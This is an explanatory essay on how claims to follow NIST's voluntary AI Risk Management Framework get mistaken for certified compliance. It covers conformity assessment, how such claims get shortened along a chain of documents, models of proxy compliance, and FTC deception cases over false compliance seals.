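# Voluntary AI frameworks cited as proof of compliance they never certified

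## What are voluntary AI frameworks, and what does certification mean?

A voluntary AI framework is a published set of recommended practices for building or using AI systems. No one has a legal duty to follow it, and its author does not check whether anyone does. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. Companies cite such frameworks on their websites with claims like "Our AI complies with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework."

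That sentence is a framework claim, meaning a statement that an organisation or product follows, aligns with or complies with a named framework. It sounds more checkable than it is, because NIST did not write requirements that an inspector could apply in the way they could apply an electrical safety standard to a kettle. The company can say which of its AI systems the claim covers, which version of the framework it used and who made the comparison, but a reader would also need those requirements to check the claim.

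### Guidance, glossaries, codes, standards and law

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023 as "a guidance document for voluntary use". Congress had asked for a voluntary framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST spent 18 months developing the text, using about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. In July 2024 it added a Generative AI Profile, which lists risks particular to generative AI and proposes actions to address them. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the profile as a way to help organisations act on "their goals and priorities". NIST also offers a Playbook of practical suggestions and tells users they may borrow "as many – or as few" as apply to them.

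Guidance of this sort sits among several other kinds of document that companies cite in much the same tone.

| Kind of document | Example | Who writes it | Does it contain requirements? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | AI RMF 1.0; Generative AI Profile | NIST, after public comment | No; it lists outcomes to choose from | Nobody, unless the user arranges it |
| Glossary | NIST's draft terminology of attacks on machine learning | NIST | No; it defines words | Nobody |
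| Code of practice | The EU's code for general-purpose AI | Outside experts, for the European Commission | Commitments, for companies that sign | Varies; for the EU's code, the Commission's AI Office |
| Management-system standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | Committees of two international standards bodies | Yes, on how an organisation runs its processes | Independent certification bodies |
| Binding law | US safety rules for children's products | Legislatures and regulators | Yes | Regulators and courts, sometimes with independent laboratories |

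Glossaries are the simplest case, because a company can use a defined term correctly or incorrectly but cannot comply with a definition. For example, on 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) issued a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, with a glossary, to provide "a common language".

The difference between guidance and a management-system standard causes more confusion because both are voluntary. No general law requires a company to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, but unlike guidance, the standard contains requirements that an outside auditor can check a company's processes against. Other voluntary programmes also involve outside checks. The US government's ENERGY STAR label for efficient appliances, for example, requires independent certification of the products that carry it.

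Even professional cataloguers can blur the distinction between voluntary frameworks and laws. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, lists the framework's status as "Enacted", a word one would expect for a statute. The OECD's catalogue entry, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), describes the framework as "non-binding".

### How the AI RMF works

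The framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and trains staff. Under Map, it records what a particular AI system is for, who might use it and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests the system for those risks, and under Manage, it decides which to act on and how. Each function has numbered categories, which are divided into subcategories. Govern has six categories and nineteen subcategories. Most subcategories describe a finished state. Govern 1.6, for instance, begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems".

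NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that some organisations "may choose to select from among the categories and subcategories". A company that uses a third of them is therefore using the framework as NIST intended.

Selection is only part of the difficulty, as a single subcategory shows. Under Measure 2.11 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". Imagine two firms that sell software for ranking job applicants. The careful firm compares rankings across sex, age and disability, using applications like those its customers receive. It brings in assessors who did not build the tool. They find that older applicants rank below equally qualified younger ones, and the firm delays the release until it fixes the problem. The careless firm runs one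 comparison between men and women on an old data set, finds a wide gap, puts the figures in a memo and ships the tool the same week.

Both firms evaluated bias and documented the results, so both can truthfully say they follow Measure 2.11. The subcategory does not specify a metric, which groups to compare, or how large a gap must be before a firm has to act. It also covers only the fairness and bias issues that the firm itself identified earlier, under the Map function.

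The careless firm might also satisfy Measure 2.6, on safety, which calls for a system's remaining risk to stay within "the risk tolerance". Under Map 1.5 the organisation determines its own tolerance, and NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST is firmer about systems that present unacceptable risks, saying that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. But except where the law already forbids something, the organisation mostly decides what is unacceptable.

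A claim to follow a named subcategory can still rule out complete neglect of that one matter. A firm with no means of listing its AI systems cannot truthfully claim Govern 1.6, and a firm that never tested for bias cannot truthfully claim Measure 2.11. However, such claims do little to distinguish careful firms from careless ones.

NIST wrote in 2023 that evaluations of the AI RMF's effectiveness "will be part of future NIST activities", and it did not present the framework as having a proven effect on safety. It also warned that using the framework would not by itself create the accountability, culture and incentives that risk management needs.

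A claim to follow a framework also needs a version number. NIST calls the AI RMF a "living document", changes the first digit of the version number only for major revisions, and planned a formal review by 2028. The White House brought the revision forward. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) page. Govern 3 covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so a company that reports following all of Govern may soon be describing text that NIST has withdrawn.

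In the summer of 2026 NIST's pages still described the revision as in progress. In April it had released a concept note for a further profile, on AI in critical infrastructure. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, uses a new name for AI in its title but still lists the framework under the old name. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* announced that a second version had already been published. The report is false. NIST's pages refer only to version 1.0 and the unfinished revision. A supplier that claims to follow "AI RMF 2.0" probably learned of it from the news and hasn't read the framework.

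### From requirement to certificate

Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets stated requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, NIST's primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), describes a process that starts with the requirement. For a water pipe, the primer's example, a standard can state the pressure the pipe must withstand and the test that shows whether a sample does. The manufacturer may use any material, and two competent laboratories should still reach the same answer.

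The next step is to gather evidence through a test, an inspection or an audit of records. Someone then reviews it and decides whether the pipe meets the requirement. Either outcome has to be possible; NIST's *Conformity Assessment* entry includes a note to its definition that the process can show that a product fails.

The name for a written statement that a product meets a set of requirements depends on who signs it. A supplier that vouches for its own product makes a self-declaration. Certification, in the words of Carnahan and Phelps, comes from "an organization independent of the manufacturer and the user". According to the Standards Portal, a reference site on US standards, a buyer may run its own tests but does not certify. Self-declaration suits products whose failure would do little harm, or markets where the authorities can punish false declarations and pull bad products from sale.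 Under the international rules for self-declaration, the supplier should keep supporting documents, such as test reports.

A certificate gives little assurance if the certifier is incompetent. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent to certify. A buyer can't learn anything about a product from an accredited certifier's name on a document if that certifier never examined the product. Accreditation bodies declare their own conformity with an international standard, and in some systems staff from similar bodies also assess them.

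In one of its programmes, NIST evaluates US bodies that carry out or oversee conformity assessment. Under the federal regulation that governs the programme, as reproduced on LegalFix, "NIST does not perform conformity assessments as part of the program". The regulation is unrelated to the AI RMF, but it shows that NIST can have a formal role in certification without having examined the product.

Every certificate also has a scope, which is the sites, activities, products and dates it covers. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a coffee pot, a standard that covers only the cord's safety gives no assurance about the heating element. The scope of a management-system certificate is a set of organisational processes, so the certificate is not a test result for any product. Buyers can look up certified organisations and the scope of each certificate in lists that certification bodies publish.

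Time limits on certification matter because a product can change after its test, and a company can follow its procedures less carefully after its audit. Certifiers therefore repeat some or all of the checks, a practice known as surveillance. US rules for radio transmitters require certification bodies to retest samples of products they have already certified and report to the regulator each year.

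Certification against the AI RMF can't begin, because the framework sets no figure for a test to check, such as the pressure a pipe must withstand. NIST has not set up a scheme for accredited certifiers to issue certificates against the framework, so there is no expiry date to look for. An audit firm can still turn the subcategories into its own criteria and report on whether a client meets them. The report may be useful, but its result depends on those criteria, so a buyer would need to read them. I.S. Partners, an audit firm that sells AI RMF services, acknowledges on its *NIST AI RMF* page that the framework "does not offer a formal certification".

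### "No such thing" as complying

In 2016, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, addressed the same problem with an older NIST document, the 2014 Cybersecurity Framework. That framework groups security practices under five functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Companies often asked whether complying with it meant meeting the FTC's requirements.

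The staff replied that the question rested on a mistake. An organisation uses the Cybersecurity Framework to take stock of its security, set its own goals and plan improvements. The Framework is not a standard or a checklist, they wrote, and "it doesn't include specific requirements or elements". In that respect, "there's really no such thing as 'complying with the Framework.'" Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, does bind companies. Under it, the agency considers whether a company's security is reasonable, given the amount and sensitivity of the data it holds, the size and complexity of its operations, and the cost of the available tools.

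They still found that the framework's five functions were a good fit for the failures alleged in the agency's past cases. In the case against the hotel company Wyndham, for example, the FTC alleged that the firm had not monitored its network for malware from an earlier intrusion, a task that belongs under Respond. Intruders got in three times in 21 months and compromised more than 619,000 payment card numbers. A company that worked through the framework seriously would have been attending to the right things, but that alone would not mean it had passed the legal test.

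The argument about compliance applies almost unchanged to the AI RMF. NIST likens the AI RMF to the Cybersecurity Framework and describes the AI RMF's aim as being "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". If anything, the argument is stronger for the AI RMF, because its tables list only categories and subcategories. Subcategories in the Cybersecurity Framework also point to sections of detailed technical standards, which can make a security claim somewhat more precise.

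The reassuring part of the staff's answer applies less well to AI. The staff based it on about 60 data-security settlements over roughly fifteen years, which showed what the agency treats as unreasonable. The 2016 post cites no similar record for AI, so it is no basis for assuming that work under Map or Measure matches what the FTC would expect of an AI developer. The post also gives only the staff's view and doesn't bind courts. Where a legislature attaches legal consequences to following the AI RMF, the wording of the statute determines what counts as following it.

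### What each verb commits a speaker to

Companies can use many verbs besides "comply", and no authority has defined them all. Even the international vocabulary of conformity assessment does not define "conformity". Still, the common phrases can be roughly ranked by how much a company would have to show if challenged.

"Informed by" is the weakest claim. It means that the company has read the framework and made some use of it, so the company would be lying only if it had done neither.

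A company that says it is "aligned with" a framework is claiming that its practices correspond to the framework's contents, and it should be able to document how. NIST uses the word in this sense. It publishes crosswalks between the AI RMF and other frameworks and standards, and NIST (2025) describes their purpose as better "alignment". Alignment can be partial, so it is useful to ask what the company left out.

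"Conforms to" and "complies with" are much stronger claims. They imply that requirements exist, that the supplier meets all those that apply to it, and that it has evidence. A supplier may make these claims by self-declaration, provided there are requirements to meet.

Anyone who says something is "certified to" a framework is claiming that an independent body examined it and issued a certificate, which has a scope and a period of validity. This is the strongest of the phrases and the easiest to expose when false, because whether the certifier issued the certificate is a yes-or-no question.

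Only "informed by" and "aligned with" describe something a company can do with the AI RMF. A firm that wants to say more has to supply the details itself. The careful firm in the hiring example could write that it tested version 3 of its ranking tool for bias in May 2026, under Measure 2.11 of AI RMF 1.0. It could also publish the groups it compared, the metric, the results and how large a gap would have stopped it from releasing the tool. A customer could then check whether the statement was true.

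## How does guidance come to be read as proof of safety?

A company's claim about a framework often starts out accurate. Someone inside the company compares its practices with a document such as the AI RMF and writes down what matches. Other people then shorten that record for their own purposes. Even if nobody lies, the record may have become a statement that the product met a federal standard by the time it reaches a lawyer.

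### From an internal table to a legal brief

The table follows a claim made by the careless firm in the hiring example through six documents. That firm found a wide gap between men and women and shipped its ranking tool anyway. The wording is invented, but several of the steps have real counterparts.

| Document | What it says about the tool | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal mapping | "Measure 2.11: covered. See bias memo, ranking tool v3, May 2026." | The result, which was a wide gap |
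| Crosswalk table | "Our AI RMF work also covers ISO/IEC 42001." | How loosely the two texts match |
| Website trust page | "Our AI is aligned with NIST and ISO standards." | The product, the versions and the date |
| Buyer's questionnaire | "Yes", beside "Do you comply with the NIST AI RMF?" | The difference between aligning and complying |
| Contract file | "Supplier's AI risk management verified." | The fact that the supplier supplied the answer |
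| Legal brief | "The tool met federal standards for trustworthy AI." | The fact that the guidance is voluntary and NIST never saw the tool |

Researchers sometimes take the first step in published papers. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) presents CHARM, a tool for catching AI errors that spread from one stage of a task to the next, as aligned with the AI RMF. The paper supports this with its own table matching CHARM's components to NIST's functions and named risks. Such a table explains what each component is for, but experiments are needed to establish whether it works.

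Some people who make these mappings are more careful. The audit firm Eticas links its list of AI risks to 18 outside frameworks. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) grade the links by closeness and treat them as tentative. None of the ten links in their sample entry, which covers worse outcomes for protected groups, is an exact match. They explain that a harm is a different kind of thing from an activity, such as the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 calls for. Yet they also write that mapping the leakage of personal data once "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level", and a salesperson quoting this would probably omit "at the conceptual level".

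A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one framework to the parts of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists crosswalks, most of them from outside organisations. NIST staff check that each reflects the AI RMF accurately, but a listing does not imply "that either resource comprehensively covers the contents of the other". Microsoft supplied the *NIST AI RMF to ISO/IEC FDIS 42001 AI Management system Crosswalk*. It matches Govern 1.4, which calls for transparent risk-management policies, to three clauses on assessing and treating AI risk. That helps a reader find related material, but it doesn't show that a company meeting those clauses has transparent policies. Other crosswalks are coarser. The *Revised ISO/IEC 23894 Crosswalk to the NIST AI RMF* (2025), from INCITS, a US committee on information technology standards, matches the whole Govern function to ten clauses and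 sub-clauses.

Vendors also make crosswalks. The security company Data443 matches framework requirements to capabilities of its product Vaikora, and it keeps the official control numbers, which helps auditors look them up. But the numbers also make a sales document look like an audit record, even though a customer may never have switched on the capabilities it lists.

Questionnaires distort the wording the most, because a company that can only tick yes or no can't explain that it follows a framework partly, for one product, and by its own assessment. Such answers can also resurface years later, as they did for the software company SolarWinds when US regulators accused it of misleading investors.

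A lawyer building an argument from the contract file can cite research in support. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), conforming to a group of frameworks provides "a defensible basis for determining compliance" and demonstrates due diligence. The group includes the AI RMF, which is guidance, and the EU's AI Act, which is law.

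### What takes the place of what

The most common mistake is to treat following a process as proof of a safe outcome. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for permits for high-risk AI, argues that an organisation can follow the whole AI RMF and still not know whether a system is safe enough to use in a hospital. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify that aircraft are airworthy.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues used published results from a public benchmark to grade GPT-4-0314, a 2023 OpenAI model, on whether it would reveal email addresses that had appeared earlier in its input. With no examples to imitate, the model revealed none. After one example of a model disclosing such data, it revealed them in 51% of trials, and after three examples, in 84%. It received an E on Eticas's scale from A to E. The links from this risk to seven outside frameworks would have been the same had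 it received an A, because a bad result would still count as a measurement, as with the careless firm's bias memo.

Readers can also mistake a claim about an organisation for a claim about its product. A hiring-software company might have excellent review procedures but sell a ranking model that it bought last month and never reviewed. Readers of company reports face a similar problem. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported some action to reduce AI risk, but companies rarely gave enough detail to link an action to a particular risk.

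That study mainly counted the risks that companies acknowledge, so it bears on framework claims only indirectly. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, and the estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%. Eleven of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the top 100 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users. A company may be managing a risk that it doesn't mention publicly. But a reader who sees "we follow the NIST AI RMF" in an annual report often can't tell which risks the company has in mind.

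When a buyer records a supplier's own answer as "verified", self-declaration takes the place of an independent check. Official reporting schemes can also make unchecked claims look verified. In the first round of the Hiroshima AI Process's voluntary reporting framework, run by the OECD, 24 organisations described their AI risk management. Saeri and colleagues call the framework "self-attested and unverified". They add that even under its 2026 revision, a company could describe its process without naming any risk it faces.

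People also cite old versions of standards and laws as if they were current. Microsoft's crosswalk uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, not the published standard, and INCITS's *ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF Crosswalk* (2025) also relies on a draft. The changes between draft and publication may be small, but someone who cites a crosswalk won't know without checking. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised the AI RMF as a basis for a legal defence, and that Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026. A brochure that still cites the original act relies on a law that is no longer in force. Eticas avoids the problem by recording which version of its taxonomy each test used.

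### Words borrowed from glossaries

Many of the adjectives in claims that cite a framework come from glossaries. A seller that calls its model "robust, as defined by NIST" seems to be reporting a test result, but it has only cited NIST's definition of "robust".

NIST's trustworthy-AI glossary is meant to make people aware of a term's different meanings, "not to declare one specific meaning" (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*). Of its 511 terms, 218 have at least two definitions. The compilers drew on standards, peer-reviewed papers, preprints, journalism and dictionaries. When they found no written definition of a term, they sometimes used one for a similar term. NIST's *Glossary* page describes the glossary as a beta release, in the form of a spreadsheet. A definition that a seller attributes to NIST may therefore come from a preprint or a piece of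 journalism, and where a term has several definitions, the seller can pick the one that is easiest to meet.

Other organisations then reuse the definitions. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI glossary* takes its definitions from NIST's glossary unless it notes otherwise. HITRUST, which runs a certification scheme for information security, also draws on NIST's glossary for many AI terms in its *Glossary additions* and marks the ones it has altered. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses NIST's entry for AI accountability, which describes an obligation to account for one's activities and disclose the results.

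These are ordinary uses of a glossary, and none involves treating a definition as evidence. A problem arises when a supplier quotes the accountability entry in a tender, because the entry describes an obligation and the buyer still has to find out whether the supplier meets it.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), better known as 22989, is also a widely influential terminology document. INCITS's *Crosswalk between NIST AI RMF 1.0 and ISO/IEC 5338:2023* describes it as a shared foundation of the AI RMF and two international standards. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), a common definition of robustness comes from a draft of 22989: the degree to which an AI system can maintain its performance "under any circumstances". No product meets that definition literally, and no laboratory could test for it, but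 a loose reading lets any seller call a product robust.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) shows what a checkable claim would specify: the system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions, and the criteria for passing. For example, an image classifier might have to keep a stated minimum accuracy when testers add random noise of a stated severity to the pictures. Passing that test would not show that the classifier copes with fog or blur.

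Sellers should also say what they mean by "explainable." If a seller means that its hiring tool lists the three factors that counted most in each ranking, it should say so, and say whether anyone has checked that those factors drove the ranking.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has the clearest warnings. It states in a footnote that it sets no legal standard and gives nobody a legal defence. It offers its definitions as a starting point and doesn't recommend how much risk to accept. It also reports that many defences lack provable guarantees, and cites a result that if a model has any chance of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. A seller that cites the taxonomy to show that its chatbot resists attack is citing a document that explains why such resistance has limits.

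The taxonomy also goes out of date quickly. An AI lexicon from the U.S. Department of Defense cites the 2023 edition, which NIST replaced in March 2025.

### Why paper compliance persists

In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt offices, rules and procedures partly because outsiders expect them. An organisation without them looks negligent and may lose support, even if its work is good. When the rules get in the way of the work, the organisation often keeps them on paper but works differently in practice, which is called decoupling. It then has a reason to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. The article proposed this theory without testing it, so it gives a reason to expect some firms to adopt AI frameworks for show, but no estimate of how many do.

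Lauren Edelman and colleagues tested a related idea on judges in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), which analysed a random sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Employers in such cases often point to their anti-discrimination policies or grievance procedures. The researchers looked at whether judges mentioned these structures, treated them as relevant, and deferred to them, which meant inferring fair treatment from a structure's presence without examining how it worked. Deference increased over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiffs had little power and when the judge had to rule on something that nobody could observe directly.

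That last condition fits AI well, because a judge can't tell whether a ranking model is fair by looking at it. But the study covers employers' own procedures, not published frameworks, and it ends more than twenty years before the AI RMF. It gives a reason to worry about how courts might treat AI frameworks, but it isn't evidence of how they do treat them.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses game theory to show that paper compliance can also be the rational choice. In its model, a vendor sells an AI system to a deployer, such as a hospital. The vendor chooses how easy the system is to audit and how much effort to put into reducing harm (mitigation). The deployer buys the system if its auditability meets a fixed minimum, such as a procurement requirement, and then decides how closely to monitor it. The regulator can penalise the vendor if the system does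 harm and there is usable evidence.

In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 minus mitigation. The probability of usable evidence is 1 − exp(−(a + m)), where a is auditability and m is monitoring. The vendor sets auditability at the floor of 0.2. More auditability would cost money and make a penalty more likely, and the vendor has already secured the sale.

Mitigation then depends on how much the vendor fears a penalty. A deployer with high switching costs monitors less because evidence is of little use to a deployer that can't credibly threaten to leave or demand compensation. Less monitoring produces less evidence, so the vendor cuts mitigation. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but mitigates less than would be best for society. In the example, the best level of mitigation is 0.6, which prevents all harm.

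| Setting | Monitoring | Mitigation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Low switching costs, no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Low switching costs, strong independent audits | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Monitoring falls to zero in the bottom row because no harm is left to find. Independent audits are the strongest single remedy in the model, since they produce evidence the vendor doesn't control. Incident reports help if they reach the regulator in usable form. Liability that depends on the harm itself also helps.

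Raising the floor also increases mitigation in the model, which supports documentation requirements. But a vendor that meets this floor makes its system easier to audit, while a framework claim alone gives nobody any access. A buyer that accepts such a claim as sufficient has in effect set the floor at zero. Under the model's formula, if there are also no independent audits and switching is prohibitively expensive, mitigation falls to zero, compared with 0.18 at the paper's floor.

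Burnat and Davidson chose illustrative numbers rather than fitting them to data, so the table shows the direction of each effect but not its size. The model also leaves out competition between vendors and the value of a good reputation, either of which might make a vendor more careful. Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become a ritual too, because the auditor and the client may both benefit from looking rigorous.

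### How much a claim should change a buyer's mind

A supplier's claim to follow a framework can be weak but still useful evidence that the supplier is careful. If 30 of 100 suppliers are careful, and 90% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones claim alignment with a framework, then 27 careful and 42 careless suppliers make the claim. A buyer who picks one of these 69 at random has a 39% chance of getting a careful supplier, compared with 30% when picking from all 100.

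Suppose the buyer instead uses a check that 80% of careful suppliers and 10% of careless ones pass. Twenty-four careful and seven careless suppliers get through, so the chance that a chosen supplier is careful rises to 77%. The check turns away six careful suppliers, more than the three that make no claim, but it is still far more informative than the claim because so few careless suppliers pass it. Careful suppliers are eight times as likely as careless ones to pass the check, but only one and a half times as likely to make the claim.

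With these numbers, a buyer learns more from a missing claim than from a claim. Only three careful suppliers stay silent, against 28 careless ones, so a silent supplier has about a 10% chance of being careful. But this depends on careful firms being willing to make the claim. If half of them kept quiet, perhaps because their lawyers objected to the word "comply", only 15 of the 57 claimants (26%) would be careful, and a claim would be a slightly bad sign. All these percentages are made up. The real ones depend on which firms join voluntary schemes, which researchers have studied in other industries.

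Claims to follow a framework also have practical uses. People who build, buy and regulate AI need common terms, and the *EU-US Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* calls terminology "a necessary basis for technical standards". The introduction to ISO/IEC 22989 says that shared concepts let buyers compare the products on the market. A buyer with forty suppliers can ask each of them the same question about Measure 2.11 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which is much less work than reading forty different company policies. For a small firm with no compliance staff, the AI RMF is a free list of things to think about, and NIST lets the firm start with a few of them. Even a modest claim may mean that someone at the firm has written down for the first time who is responsible for its AI.

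Voluntary reporting can also develop into standardized, mandatory reporting. Saeri and colleagues cite climate reporting, where companies first published emissions in inconsistent formats, then gained a common framework, and later had to report by law. When the United Kingdom made listed companies publish their emissions in annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Saeri and colleagues suggest that AI reports should likewise cover a specified set of controls and name the risk that each one addresses. But the law required the British companies to report figures that outsiders could compare, whereas a bare claim to follow a framework is voluntary and provides no such figures.

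## When does citing a framework in marketing become deception?

A company may not lie about following a framework, even a voluntary one. In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive claims about optional programmes as well as binding rules. A vendor that names NIST on its website is responsible for what its customers reasonably conclude from the reference.

### The three-part test

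The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement to a committee of Congress, summarising principles from earlier cases. A seller's representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC does not have to show that the seller intended to deceive, or that any particular customer was misled.

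The FTC looks at an advertisement as a whole, so true sentences about a framework can still create a false impression. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways, and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false meaning. Accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, because some people read only the headline. If a company aims its marketing at a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

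Sellers are not liable for far-fetched readings. The policy statement quotes a 1963 decision observing that selling American-made Danish pastry is not deceptive, even though a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also generally leaves puffery alone. Puffery is obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously, and "We care deeply about responsible AI" probably qualifies. A sentence that names a NIST document is harder to excuse as puffery, because it sounds like a fact someone could look up.

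Materiality is seldom hard to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a company is unlikely to advertise something it thinks its customers don't care about. It also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety, and says that another agency's finding about a product may be material. A buyer who thinks NIST has approved a hiring tool believes that an agency has made such a finding.

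The careless firm in the hiring example shipped its tool despite the gap it had found between men and women. Under the test, the easiest claim to attack would be "Certified to the NIST AI RMF", which is false if no independent body examined anything. If a consultant sold the firm a certificate, the claim has some basis in fact, but buyers may still think that NIST endorses the certificate. Under the rule about two meanings, the firm would be liable for that impression if it was reasonable.

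"Compliant with the NIST AI RMF" is also risky. A human-resources manager could reasonably take the phrase to mean that the tool meets requirements set by NIST, even if the firm says it only meant that it had worked through the framework's subcategories. The framework has no such requirements, a point FTC staff made about NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in 2016. A specialist in AI risk would know this, so much depends on whom the firm was addressing, and a public website addresses both specialists and non-specialists.

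"Aligned with the NIST AI RMF" is the hardest claim to challenge, because the careless firm did evaluate bias and document the results. Regulators would have to argue that the page as a whole implied something more. That might be easy if the phrase sat under the heading "Proven fair to every applicant", but it would be hard if the phrase appeared in a plain list of documents the firm had consulted. Regulators could also argue that the firm misled buyers by not disclosing the gap it had found. The FTC counts an omission as misleading when buyers need the missing information to avoid a false belief, though it says not all omissions are deceptive. If the meaning isn't clear from the page, the FTC may need outside evidence of how customers understood it, such as a survey.

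The policy statement gives another reason to expect deception in the market for hiring tools. The FTC is more reluctant to bring deception cases over inexpensive products that people buy often and can easily judge, because their sellers depend on repeat business. Hiring tools are expensive and rarely bought, and customers have trouble telling an unfair ranking from a fair one.

### Seals that no one awarded

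The FTC has already applied this reasoning to companies that displayed compliance badges. The closest cases concern the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US law that protects the privacy and security of certain health information.

According to the FTC's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023), the online counselling service BetterHelp prominently displayed a seal attesting to its HIPAA compliance, close to several other seals that third parties had provided. Its customer-service staff told people that they could see "our HIPAA certification" at the bottom of its web pages. But no government agency or other third party had reviewed the company's practices for HIPAA compliance. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the FTC said the seal stayed up from September 2013 to December 2020.

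The FTC announced a proposed settlement with BetterHelp in March 2023. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC to BetterHelp* (2023) reports that the FTC made it final on 14 July. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million, which the FTC said would fund partial refunds. The order also bans the company from sharing health data for advertising and requires it to obtain independent privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. In its public response, BetterHelp said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing and that its site had since obtained an outside certification.

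That $7.8 million is a poor guide to what a false seal costs, because only one of the eight counts concerned the seal. The other seven concerned BetterHelp's handling of customers' health information and what it told them about that handling. The FTC alleged that the company had passed email addresses and answers to health questions to Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising, after promising to keep such information private.

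The eighth count nevertheless carries over best to AI frameworks. In it, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had misrepresented that an agency or third party had reviewed its practices and found that they met HIPAA's requirements. The count did not allege that BetterHelp had broken HIPAA, and an investigator can establish that no review took place without judging the practices themselves. The same argument would work against a false claim of review under a voluntary framework such as the AI RMF, even though HIPAA is binding law.

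One remedy in the FTC's BetterHelp order forbids the company to misrepresent that it adheres to, complies with or is certified by any privacy, security "or any other compliance program" sponsored by a government or standard-setting organisation. If BetterHelp falsely claimed to comply with the AI RMF, the FTC could argue that it had broken the order. BetterHelp might reply that the framework is guidance and not a compliance programme.

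The case of SkyMed, which sells emergency travel services, better shows the consequences of displaying a seal when no consumer refunds are involved. In December 2020 the FTC alleged that the company had shown a "HIPAA Compliance" seal on every page of its website for nearly five years, again without any review by an agency or third party. SkyMed had also left a database of 130,000 membership records, some with health information, open to anyone on the internet. The settlement required it to tell affected customers, set up a security programme, undergo outside assessments every two years and have a senior executive certify each year that it was obeying the order. The FTC announced no payment, but at the time each violation of a final order could bring a civil penalty of up to $43,280.

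The SkyMed case also shows that a company can keep giving false reassurance after a security failure. After a security researcher reported the open database, SkyMed told customers that no medical information had been visible. According to the FTC, the company had confirmed that the database was public and then deleted it without checking what it contained.

Henry Schein Practice Solutions sold office software to dentists. The FTC (2016) alleged that for two years the company advertised its Dentrix G5 product as encrypting patient data and helping dentists meet their duties under HIPAA. The FTC said the company knew that the product used a weaker method of masking data than the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST recommends. Schein agreed to pay $250,000 and to tell every customer who bought the product in that period that it did not provide industry-standard encryption. Mondaq's *Henry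 Schein Practice Solutions, Inc. to Pay $250,000 Under Final FTC Order* dates the final order to 20 May.

The customers in the Schein case were dentists, and their being professionals did not help the seller. Dentists usually know very little about encryption, just as most buyers of AI hiring tools are experts in recruitment who can't assess a ranking model. The case also involved a real technical standard. An engineer can inspect the software to see whether it uses the Advanced Encryption Standard, but no inspection of the software could show whether it is "aligned" with the AI RMF.

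All three companies settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's allegations or its reading of the seals. Still, the cases suggest a consistent view inside the agency, because they date from three presidencies and no commissioner voted against any of the final orders.

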